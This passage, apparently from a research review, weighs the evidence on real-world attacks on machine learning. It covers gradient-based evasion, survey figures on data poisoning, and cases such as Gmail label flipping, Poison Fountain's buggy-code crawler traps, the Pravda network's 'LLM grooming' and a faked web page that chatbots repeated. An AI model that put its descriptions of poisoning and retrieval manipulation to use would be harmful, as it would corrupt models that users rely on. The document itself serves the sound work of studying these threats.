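The winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, and third place went to one person working alone. Both entries relied on expert knowledge of how web pages work. The winning attack used the fewest queries, but the two winners had 42 days to produce it, or 84 person-days, while the person in third place needed at most 12. The winners' total is seven times as large (the paper says eight), although nobody knows how many of those days they spent working. The fourth team probably automated its attack and put in little labour.

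Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts are a poor measure of the resources an attack takes. Two of them, David Freeman and Kevin Roundy, had been in a Dagstuhl working group that concluded nearly the opposite, deciding that the number of queries would be a useful measure in most cases and that resources that are hard to quantify were usually best left out.

The contest is weaker evidence about gradients. The contestants weren't criminals, and the rules penalized queries, which automated attacks need in large numbers. The winners first planned to use a standard academic method, querying the detectors until they could build a surrogate. They said they dropped the plan when they saw that a rival had a perfect score with only 343 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account of the timing, but they think the team might have gone ahead if there had been no public leaderboard.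 So at least one skilled team turned to expertise partly because the rules penalized queries. Real attackers would face the same pressure only from systems that limit queries.

In an appendix, they describe a similar contest from 2020 in which attackers had to get 50 pieces of malware past a set of detectors. The winners beat every detector by hiding the malware inside other programs. They knew of more complex methods but reported that simple ones were enough.

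### What researchers publish

The slogan also implies that researchers do compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, although companies also use simpler models. Images were the test data in 63% of the 88 papers, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. About a fifth tested a system in real use. The review shows several differences between research and practice, but it did not count how many of the attacks used gradients.

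More than half of the papers measured cost, usually as a number of queries or a loss of accuracy. Only three gave an amount in money, such as a few hundred dollars for a projector that can fool an object detector, and Apruzzese and colleagues found none that counted human effort. The papers also used basic terms inconsistently. One used "gray-box" for an attacker who knows everything except the training data, while another called the same attacker "white-box".

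Apruzzese and colleagues classify 18 of the 88 papers they reviewed as being about poisoning, 11 of them from 2021. They guess that researchers were responding to a 2020 survey in which companies named poisoning as their main worry. Twelve of the 18 papers present attacks. In eight of those, even the weakest attacker considered has some of the victim's actual training data, and in three of the eight that attacker can read and change all of it. An attacker could plausibly have a sample when the data comes from the public web, but full control is a lot to assume. None of the three papers that give costs in money is about poisoning. These are small numbers, and the reviewers warn against reading trends into the threat-model entries because each paper describes a different scenario.

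### Whole systems and costs

The paper ends with four recommendations. Two are about closer cooperation with industry and sharing code without fear of blame. The other two are about threat models.

Apruzzese and colleagues want a threat model to cover the whole system that an attacker faces. An attacker might know every parameter of an image classifier but nothing about the software that resizes pictures before the classifier gets them. Most papers would call this attacker white-box, even though their knowledge of the whole system is limited. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest dropping the "box" terms and stating, for each component, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero. For poisoning, the description should include the components that collect the training data.

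They also want threat models to include costs. The attacker's expected gain and cost determine how likely an attack is, and that likelihood combined with the potential damage gives the risk. The defender then compares the risk with the price of a countermeasure. A devastating attack may not be worth defending against if nobody would bother to launch it. Costs should include people's time, which researchers could estimate roughly from how long it took to write the attack code.

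One of the reviewers worried about where this might lead, and wrote that a defence is useful if it holds up when the attacker can only send queries, but not if it works only because the attacker doesn't know about it. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that it would be better if every defence worked against attackers with perfect knowledge, but they objected to journals and conferences rejecting a paper merely because it assumes an attacker who knows less.

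The economic argument is about the cost of building attack tools, not the cost of computing gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote on Twitter that the optimization is "not the expensive part". The expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common signature for defenders to block. If Berlin is right, criminals skip gradients because gradients would save them little on that work.

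### How others have used the claim

Later papers have cited the slogan with varying care. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) accurately reports that Apruzzese and colleagues were unable to identify an attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* credits Apruzzese and colleagues with observing that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade intrusion detection, and argues that most defences against gradient attacks offer a low return in that field. But the attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues examined at the security company were phishing pages, not network intrusions, so their failure to find such an attacker is weak evidence about intrusion detection.

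The phishers in the July 2022 sample also don't fit the assumption in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that attackers without gradients try random changes. They seem to have used tricks they already knew.

### Does it hold for poisoning?

Parts of the argument apply directly to poisoning. Cost matters to poisoners too, and they also face a whole system, because the poison has to survive whatever collects, filters and labels the data before any model trains on it. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when its ordinary users can't tell whether, when or why something happened. They had systems like Facebook's in mind, but the description fits a training pipeline even better.

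The case for guessing is weaker for poisoning, because a poisoner has to wait so long to learn whether a poison worked. The team that used the fewest queries in the contest still needed 320. If the victim retrains once a month, 320 guesses would take almost 27 years.

A poisoner who gets only one or two attempts can choose a poison that should work on almost any model, such as the one used in the dictionary attack on spam filters, or test the poison on a surrogate model first. Slow feedback could therefore lead attackers away from optimization or towards it, and evidence from phishing can't settle which. Outsiders rarely have the data to train a good surrogate, which favors crude poison, though gradient matching needs little poison.

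Poisoning also differs in the order of events. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must move first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a new model on them. But in a poisoning attack, training on the attacker's examples causes the damage, even when the victim labels them correctly, as in the dictionary attack.

Poisoning attacks are also harder to notice than phishing. Anyone can inspect a phishing page, and one company's detector sent analysts thousands of doubtful pages in a month. A poisoned example may be one of millions, and its effect appears later, in a model that could be making mistakes for innocent reasons. The lack of known attackers who compute gradients is therefore weaker evidence about poisoning than about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues call for better forensic methods to investigate attacks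 on machine learning, and cite two recent examples, one of which is a technique for tracing data poisoning in neural networks.

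## What do surveys show about attackers' access and the attacks companies have seen?

Many companies fear poisoning, but few can describe a case of it. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organizations and asked which of eleven attacks on machine learning would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, more than chose any other attack, and four chose backdoors. (Each organization had one choice but the published answers add up to 29, so at least one count is wrong.)

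The question was about damage, so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought each attack was. The interviewers, who worked at Microsoft, suspected that poisoning stood out partly because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. Only six of the 28 organizations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with any kind of attack on machine learning. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing and malware, said that these attacks looked "futuristic". Most of the 28 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government, and none was a startup, so a broader sample would probably have been even less willing to spend money on the problem.

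People also worry more about poisoning when they are asked about it directly. In their 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues first asked about the most pressing security challenges in respondents' daily work, without naming any attack. Respondents mentioned poisoning seven times and conventional security problems 35 times. When the questionnaire later described several attacks, they rated poisoning as the most relevant. The list included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it.

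Practitioners who had seen someone get around an AI system were no more worried about any of the attacks than those who hadn't. Those who knew the research on attacks were more worried, although they were no more likely to have seen one. Similarly, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern was linked to a background in security rather than in machine learning, but they surveyed only 12 people. Apruzzese and colleagues guess that the fears recorded in 2020 led researchers to write more about poisoning, but the research may also make people worry.

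Companies still worry about data poisoning. *Unmitigated* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a Mastercard report that lists data poisoning as a cause of model errors. It also quotes the energy company GE Vernova, which requires its suppliers to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources, partly to protect against poisoning. These passages show what companies are preparing for, but neither describes an attack.

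### Attacks that practitioners report

In the 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 practitioners (17.3%) said someone had got around their AI systems at least once. Grosse and colleagues asked them what had happened, and most of the descriptions had little to do with attacks on machine learning.

| What the reply described | Number of replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach or privacy problem, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
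| Another conventional attack, such as the theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific | 9 |

Even some of the five replies in the first two rows are doubtful. Two of the people who described evasion wrote about self-driving cars that misread images, and they weren't sure anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One person who described poisoning mentioned only "ML systems being retrained to provide false outputs", without saying who did it or how.

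The other poisoning reply is the one about the labellers who stalled or sabotaged the work. Stalling delays a model without corrupting its data, so even the survey's clearest case is only partly about poisoning. According to the reply, the labellers feared automation. That motive fits their method, because a model that arrived late or worked badly would protect their jobs without having to make a particular mistake.

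Some respondents mentioned poisoning again when explaining why they considered it relevant. One was the person whose malware detector got worse because of a badly configured filter. Another had seen poisoning in a penetration test, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. Both might have been counted as victims in a survey whose only question was "Have you experienced data poisoning?" A third respondent described real adversaries, users who tried one comment after another to learn what would trigger a spam filter and then shared the results. This is evasion by trial and error, much like what people from industry described at Dagstuhl.

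Two replies out of 139 is 1.4%. A sample this small leaves a lot of room for chance, and the usual formula for a margin of error gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval is better suited to rare events:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share (2/139), $n$ is the number of respondents (139), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 0.4% to 5.1%. Counting only the labellers gives 0.1% to 4.0%.

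This interval accounts for only sampling error and assumes that the respondents were a random sample of practitioners. Grosse and colleagues instead recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online communities for people who work with machine learning. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little about the subject, hadn't been exposed to it or thought it irrelevant to their work. Their absence would make attacks look more common than they are. Another declined because of confidentiality, which could have the opposite effect. As many as 35 respondents may have been academics with no industry experience. About 40% worked for organizations that were still starting to develop models or getting them ready for use, and so had had little time to be attacked.

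The nine vague replies matter more than any of this. If all of them had been about poisoning, the share would rise from 1.4% to 7.9%, which is outside the interval. The 1.4% therefore measures the share of people in this group who recognized an attack as poisoning, chose to report it and described it clearly enough for a researcher to classify. It could be far from the share of companies that were attacked.

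### The 26% figure

A more recent survey produced a far higher number. In 2025 IO (formerly ISMS.online), a company that sells compliance software, announced that 26% of 3,001 security managers surveyed in the UK and US worked for organizations that had fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025).

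The difference between 1.4% and 26% is too large to be chance, because with 3,001 respondents the margin of error on 26% is less than two percentage points. Poisoning may have become more common in the three years between the surveys, as many more companies adopted AI. But 26% would mean about 780 victims in this sample, and most of them would have had to notice an attack that is hard to detect.

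The surveys also put different questions to different groups. Grosse and colleagues asked an open question of people who mostly build models, then read the answers and removed the off-topic ones. The IO figure counts yes answers from security managers, many of whom may never have trained a model. Some may have been thinking of a chatbot that repeated false information from the web, or of a poisoning attempt that failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* says data poisoning happens when attackers "seek to interfere" with training data, which would include failed attempts. IO also sells products to companies worried about security, so it benefits from an alarming result.

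The 26% may be right, but a figure like this can shrink a lot when people have to describe what happened to them. In the 2022 survey, 24 people reported an incident, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Without such descriptions, the 26% is better evidence of what security managers believe than of what attackers have done.

### How much of the data outsiders can reach

Attacks might be rare because attackers can't access the data. Practitioners in the 2022 survey who explained why poisoning was irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders had no access to their training data. One wrote that the company's data came from clinical studies it ran itself.

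In their 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of the respondents' projects and open to the public in 6.6%. A backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the model's inputs, which only 4.7% of respondents gave outsiders. By comparison, 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, which is enough for many evasion attacks. This may partly explain why descriptions of real attacks are so often about evasion.

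The researchers then compared these answers with the attacks in the survey by Cinà and colleagues, which mostly concern images. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers from that survey, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. The table adds a seventeenth paper from elsewhere. Few companies let outsiders edit their data directly, so the table's last column shows how much of the practitioners' data came from public sources, where an attacker might have tampered with it.

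| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that altered this much | Backdoor papers that altered this much | Practitioners who took this much from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | – | – | 30.3% |

(Two of the figures are upper limits because the answer options in the questionnaire didn't match the ranges. About a fifth of respondents skipped the question.)

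Companies tended to take either a lot of their data from public sources or very little. The range that researchers studied most, 10% to 30%, was the least common in practice. This is the main evidence for the complaint that research assumes attackers can do more than they really can.

If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because no attacker controls everything that a company takes from the public web. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 examples and gets 2,000 of them from public sources. An attack that needs to alter 10% of the training data would have to alter 1,000 examples, or half of the public ones. For a large dataset such as LAION-400M, tampering with 0.01% of the data would cost about $60, so tampering with 10% would cost about $60,000, even if enough of the web addresses were for sale at the same price.

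However, the complaint doesn't apply to all poisoning research. Gradient matching altered 0.05% of the images in ImageNet, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Many companies unknowingly allow enough access for attacks like these. The first attack uses gradients and the second doesn't, so we can't infer from limited access whether attackers need optimization. Limited access does rule out many older attacks on a model's overall accuracy, whether or not they use gradients.

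### Indirect routes

A company can restrict access to its training data but still collect that data from public sources that anyone can edit. Among practitioners whose data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, at least 42% used some, and 10% got more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues point out that nobody knows what checks companies run on public data, or how well published attacks would get past them.

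Ready-made models give attackers another route. Almost half of the practitioners (48.1%) took a model that someone else had trained and fine-tuned it on their own data, and only 24.3% said they used no outside models. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a popular model can reach all the companies that build on it without touching their data. Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor, but an attacker who expects fine-tuning can try to make the backdoor survive it. Of the 32 backdoor papers, 12 covered this route.

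Companies that depend on outside suppliers may not see these attacks as their problem. One organization told Kumar and colleagues that it bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Security analysts at other organizations assumed that software libraries from companies such as Google and Facebook were already secure against these attacks.

We can learn little from the survey figures on access about poisoning by insiders, which is one of the easiest ways to poison a model and the method used in the only clear case that practitioners described. Grosse and colleagues looked at what outsiders could reach, which is the right question for an attacker on the web. But the labellers in the 2022 survey worked for a partner company and had been given access to the data, and a practitioner could truthfully call such a dataset closed to the public.

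Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six kinds of attack they studied remain relevant, because for each one at least some respondents ran systems that gave an attacker the access the research assumes. This shows that the attacks are possible, but not that they happen. The finding also depends on practitioners knowing how outsiders can reach their data, and the researchers warn that the real exposure may be greater than the survey shows.

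Practitioners who knew more about AI security didn't seem any more likely to keep their data closed. Companies probably keep data private for commercial or legal reasons, with protection against poisoning as a side effect. Experience with AI mattered a little more, as companies that had worked with it longer tended to use less public data.

The researchers ran the survey from April to July 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. They sought people who worked directly with models or data and excluded those who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. More than half of the respondents used data with fewer than 1,000 values per example, which is small for image or language models. The 71.6% figure therefore describes companies that train modest models on their own records. A company that builds a product on a large language model is exposed to whatever the model's developer collected from the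 web, however carefully the company guards its own files. A similar survey today would probably find more indirect exposure, but there is no recent survey of similar size to confirm this.

### Incident records and disclosure policies

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary security practices. Public incident reports don't depend on who answers a questionnaire, but these left out so much about the company and its AI application that the researchers couldn't properly investigate what the attackers wanted.

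Other databases are much larger. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues compared nine databases in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) and later updated the counts to July 2026. The monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had more than 16,600 entries, while a set of AI attack case studies from the research organization MITRE had 31. Most of the databases rely on media articles rather than reports from victims, and the largest mix security with other matters such as bias and the criminal use of AI. Some mainly list weaknesses that researchers have found in software, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

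One entry shows why the large totals are not a reliable count of attacks. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) records a survey by the security company Bitdefender. The monitor classified it as an incident or hazard because 59.2% of respondents said they had experienced social engineering that used AI. Anyone who cites both the survey and the database is therefore counting the same answers twice.

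Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked 264 AI vendors for disclosure policies, which tell outside researchers how to report a security flaw. They found no policy or contact address for 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws specifically. Data poisoning came up seven times, and in six of those the vendor invited reports about it. Vendors accepted reports of jailbreaks, which trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, in only three of eleven cases.

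The few vendors that mention poisoning seem to take it seriously, but their policies don't show whether attacks have happened. A vendor may list poisoning because of a real case, because a researcher reported a flaw, or because someone copied a standard list of threats. The policies are better evidence that someone who finds poisoned examples in a product's training data would often have no obvious place to report them, so the finding might never become public.

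Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 260 academic papers and 320 public incidents involving the vendors. The papers and policies concentrated on technical attacks such as poisoning and model theft, while the incidents mostly involved offensive or discriminatory output, system failures and misinformation. This is weak evidence that researchers study the wrong attacks, because the incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which depends heavily on the news, and reporters are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults people than a classifier with a hidden backdoor. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that a technical attack may be missing because the company fixed the problem quietly or nobody caught the attacker.

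Later papers can make the evidence look stronger than it is by repeating earlier findings. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on AI agents should contain. They write that attackers "overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods", such as phishing and stolen passwords, and that nobody has yet used optimized attacks on a large scale. The paper is a useful summary of what specialists believed in 2026, but it adds no new observations of attackers because it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues for its evidence.

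### Would a victim notice?

All these sources depend on someone noticing the attack. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 organizations that gave a clear answer said they lacked the right tools. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists attacks on a model's integrity, including poisoning, among the incidents that still have no clear procedure for detecting them or finding out who was responsible.

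In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average answer was 50, with about a quarter of the answers below 25 and a quarter above 75. Random guesses would look roughly the same, and the researchers decided that the answers contained too little information to use. They had the same problem with a question about how easily practitioners could judge the quality of their training data.

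A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose a share $a$ of companies has suffered poisoning, a share $d$ of those companies notices and reports it, and a share $f$ of the remaining companies reports poisoning by mistake. The share of companies that report poisoning is then

$$r = a\,d + (1 - a)\,f$$

A survey measures only $r$, the share of companies that report being poisoned, and not $a$, the share that were actually poisoned. If no company reports poisoning by mistake, a result of 1.4% could mean that 2% were poisoned and about 70% of them reported it, or that 14% were poisoned and a tenth of them reported it. Mistaken reports can also make the result far too high. If 1% of companies had been poisoned and all of them reported it, but a quarter of the rest mistakenly did too, the survey would find about 26%. More respondents would make $r$ more precise, but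 the survey still wouldn't measure $a$.

Whether a company notices poisoning also depends on the kind, since targeted attacks and backdoors barely affect ordinary test results. The poisoned model may also be the one that screens security alerts. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a poisoned language model that misclassifies these alerts, so the people who would investigate an attack might never hear of it.

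A company that sees a model misbehaving still has to find the cause. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that the operators of a system often lack the facts themselves, because they kept too few logs or the records have been lost. To blame a system for some harm, an investigator has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without it. With poisoning, the investigator also has to show that the model would have behaved differently without certain training examples. The most direct test is to retrain the model without them, which is expensive for a large model and requires knowing which examples to remove.

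Surveys and incident records therefore overrepresent clumsy or obvious attacks. This affects the comparison between crude poison and optimized poison, which researchers often design to look normal. If attackers used both kinds equally often, but victims noticed half of the crude attacks and only one in fifty of the optimized ones, the reports would contain 25 crude attacks for every optimized one. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Crude poison can also be hard to spot.

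The 2022 survey, with only two reports of poisoning, is also too small to show which methods poisoners prefer. Even if half of all reported poisonings were optimized, two reports chosen at random would include no optimized attack a quarter of the time. One of the two replies doesn't indicate the method. The other describes sabotage by people with an obvious grievance, which may be why the company knew about it. A few wrong labels from someone with no known motive would have looked like ordinary mistakes.

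## How have people tried to poison systems in use?

Surveys give a rough idea of how often people report poisoning, but individual cases show more about how attackers work. In several cases that journalists and security writers call poisoning, the attacker's material probably never reached a model's training data.

### Systems that learn from their users

In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter. Users taught it to make racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of people. The attackers needed only a Twitter account. They didn't have to know anything about the model, because Tay's immediate replies showed them what worked.

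MITRE's collection of AI attacks lists Tay as a case of poisoning, but some of Tay's posts involved no learning. Users discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they typed after the words "repeat after me". Some of its worst posts were these repetitions, while Tay generated others itself. Microsoft never published a full account of how Tay learned, so outsiders can't tell how many of the posts came from changes to the model.

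The attacks on Gmail are a clearer case. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, described them in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". Spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let similar emails through. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is called label flipping, and it required knowing only that reports influence the filter, which anyone can guess from the button. The hardest part was probably getting enough accounts, since a few users can't send that many reports without standing out. Bursztein recommended limiting how much of the training data a small group of users can supply, which makes the attack harder whether or not the attacker does any calculations. His account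 gives no figure for how much extra spam got through.

In 2020 someone uploaded many variants of one ransomware sample to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs and shares the results with security companies. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of that ransomware family. According to MITRE's case study, somebody had made the variants with metame, a free tool that replaces a program's instructions with equivalent ones. Many of the variants didn't run, but several antivirus companies still classified them as members of the family.

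The case resembles clean-label poisoning, but metame follows fixed rules and doesn't calculate how a file will affect a detector. MITRE concludes that the files poisoned detectors' training data, though it gives no figure for the damage to any detector. Nobody has established who uploaded the files or why. Someone may just have been trying out the tool.

Online sellers have the most obvious reason to poison a system, because a better place in the recommendations earns them money. *Large-scale Fake Click Detection for E-commerce Recommendation Systems* (2021), a study of Alibaba's shopping site Taobao by researchers from Alibaba and Chinese universities, describes one method. The site pairs products in its recommendations when the same people tend to click on both. A seller can hire people to click on a popular product and then on the seller's own, so that the system learns to show the two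 together.

A standard formula for this kind of recommendation shows why it works. The similarity between products $i$ and $j$ is

$$s(i,j) = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}$$

Here $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of people who clicked on each product, and $n_{ij}$ is the number who clicked on both. Suppose that 10,000 people have clicked on a popular phone and 50 on an obscure phone case, with one person in both groups. The similarity is 0.0014. If the seller hires 200 people to click on both, it rises to 0.126. An honest phone case with 1,000 visitors, 400 of whom also looked at the phone, would score about the same. (The numbers are invented, and Taobao's real system is more complicated.)

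The seller doesn't need a gradient, because the formula makes it obvious what to do. The seller can also look at the phone's page to see quickly whether the clicks worked. Spammers can check their results too, by sending mail to their own Gmail accounts. These attackers can therefore work by trial and error, unlike most poisoners.

### Buggy code for web crawlers

Poison Fountain is an open attempt to poison language models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes the project, which began in January 2026. An anonymous group asks website owners to hide links on their pages. The links lead web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, to a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The group regards machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and wants to damage it. A member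 told the technology news site The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

Website owners can take part with almost no effort. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a free add-on for forum software, puts the links on every page automatically. According to bubbles.town, a site that reposts blogs, the project's goal is to serve a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026.

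However, the amount of poison that websites serve is weak evidence of how much reaches a model. A crawler has to follow the link, and then a developer has to keep the page and train on it. The first step seems easy. *Feeding the Crawlers*, a talk given at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, described a website that generates random pages on demand. Bots had requested more than 600 million of them. But the forum add-on also lists its poisoned pages in robots.txt, a file where site owners mark the pages that crawlers should skip. With the default settings, the add-on therefore only affects crawlers that ignore the file, and it may miss the companies that the project's founders most want to hurt.

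Nobody has published measurements of what happens in the later steps. Landymore writes that it is not yet clear whether AI companies can easily remove the bad code from their data.

Poison Fountain's aim also doesn't match the research behind it. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the founders drew on research showing that a small amount of malicious data can significantly impair a model. The best-known example is the 250-document backdoor by Souly and colleagues, which depended on a trigger phrase so rare that the model learned almost nothing about it from the rest of the training data. Poison Fountain uses no trigger and tries to make models worse at programming in general, so its buggy code has to compete with all the working code in the training data. In this kind of attack, called availability poisoning, the small number of documents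 that can plant a backdoor may have no noticeable effect. Developers also have plenty of practice with buggy code, since people have accidentally published it for decades.

### The Pravda network

The largest campaign that researchers have described is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. The network had 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of a report from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and write very little themselves.

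In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. It called this "LLM grooming". DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, considers this aim almost certain in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The operators don't need to know anything about a particular model if they assume that developers collect text from the web.

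DFRLab found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers train on, and reported further signs that language models had taken them in. A monthly Common Crawl collection holds two to three billion pages, so even if it included every article from 2024, they would make up less than 0.2% of it. That share would be larger than the 0.05% of ImageNet that Geiping and colleagues altered, but the articles cover a year of news in dozens of languages, and only a small fraction of them make any one false claim.

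Pravda's claims may also reach training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Developers value Wikipedia as training data and are much less likely to discard one of its pages than a page from an obscure news site. A Wikipedia sentence that relies on a Pravda article may repeat its claim, even though the link doesn't copy the article itself into the training data.

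Developers can also remove the network's sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, reports that the model's developers excluded domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. If they're right, earlier models had less protection, though a general filter for low-quality text might have caught some of the articles.

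The main dispute is over how much the network affects chatbots' answers. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

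They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its study's questions or its rules for judging the answers, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot warned that a claim was false. These are good reasons to distrust the 33%. In a small informal test in November 2025, UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both rejected the claims.

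Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining citations to "data voids", topics on which few reliable sources exist. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered, and none came in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all types of question, so data voids are a better explanation.

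This inference seems too strong. A propagandist who can't compete with thousands of ordinary articles about a major event would do best with stories that nobody else covers. Anyone who invents a story starts with a data void, because no reliable source has written about something that didn't happen. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Lawfare treats the two explanations as compatible, attributing some chatbot errors to false stories that spread through fringe websites and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

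The citations are also evidence about live search, not training. A chatbot that cites a web page has usually just looked it up, whereas a model can repeat a claim it learned in training without citing anything. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. So most of the false answers didn't cite Pravda, and their source is unknown. The model may have learned the claims from Pravda's articles or from somewhere else. The researchers also couldn't rule out that it invented answers that fitted the questions. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help, but a wrong answer still wouldn't show which pages the model had learned it from.

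Pravda articles reached a common source of training data, and chatbots sometimes find them by live search, but this evidence doesn't show how much the articles changed any model.

### Hot dogs and rabies

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for a personal website. It ranked Germain first, based on a championship in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not repeat it as fact.

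The security writer Bruce Schneier reported the test under the headline *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), and opened by claiming that all it takes is to create a website. But the speed of the result suggests that the chatbots found the article through live search. Developers usually take months to collect data, train a model and release it, and there is no reason to think that two companies did so overnight. When some chatbots suggested the article might be a joke, Germain added the words "this is not satire", and they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. An edit to a web page can change an answer that quickly only if the chatbot is reading the page or a recent copy of it.

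Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, tried to take the title with an article about a later contest and failed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests the original article had an advantage in search results because other pages, including a BBC story that called it false, had repeated its content. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that hardly anybody had searched for the topic before, which made it easy to dominate. Both explanations are about how search engines rank pages. The hot-dog test manipulated retrieval, so it is not evidence of whether a website can change a trained model.

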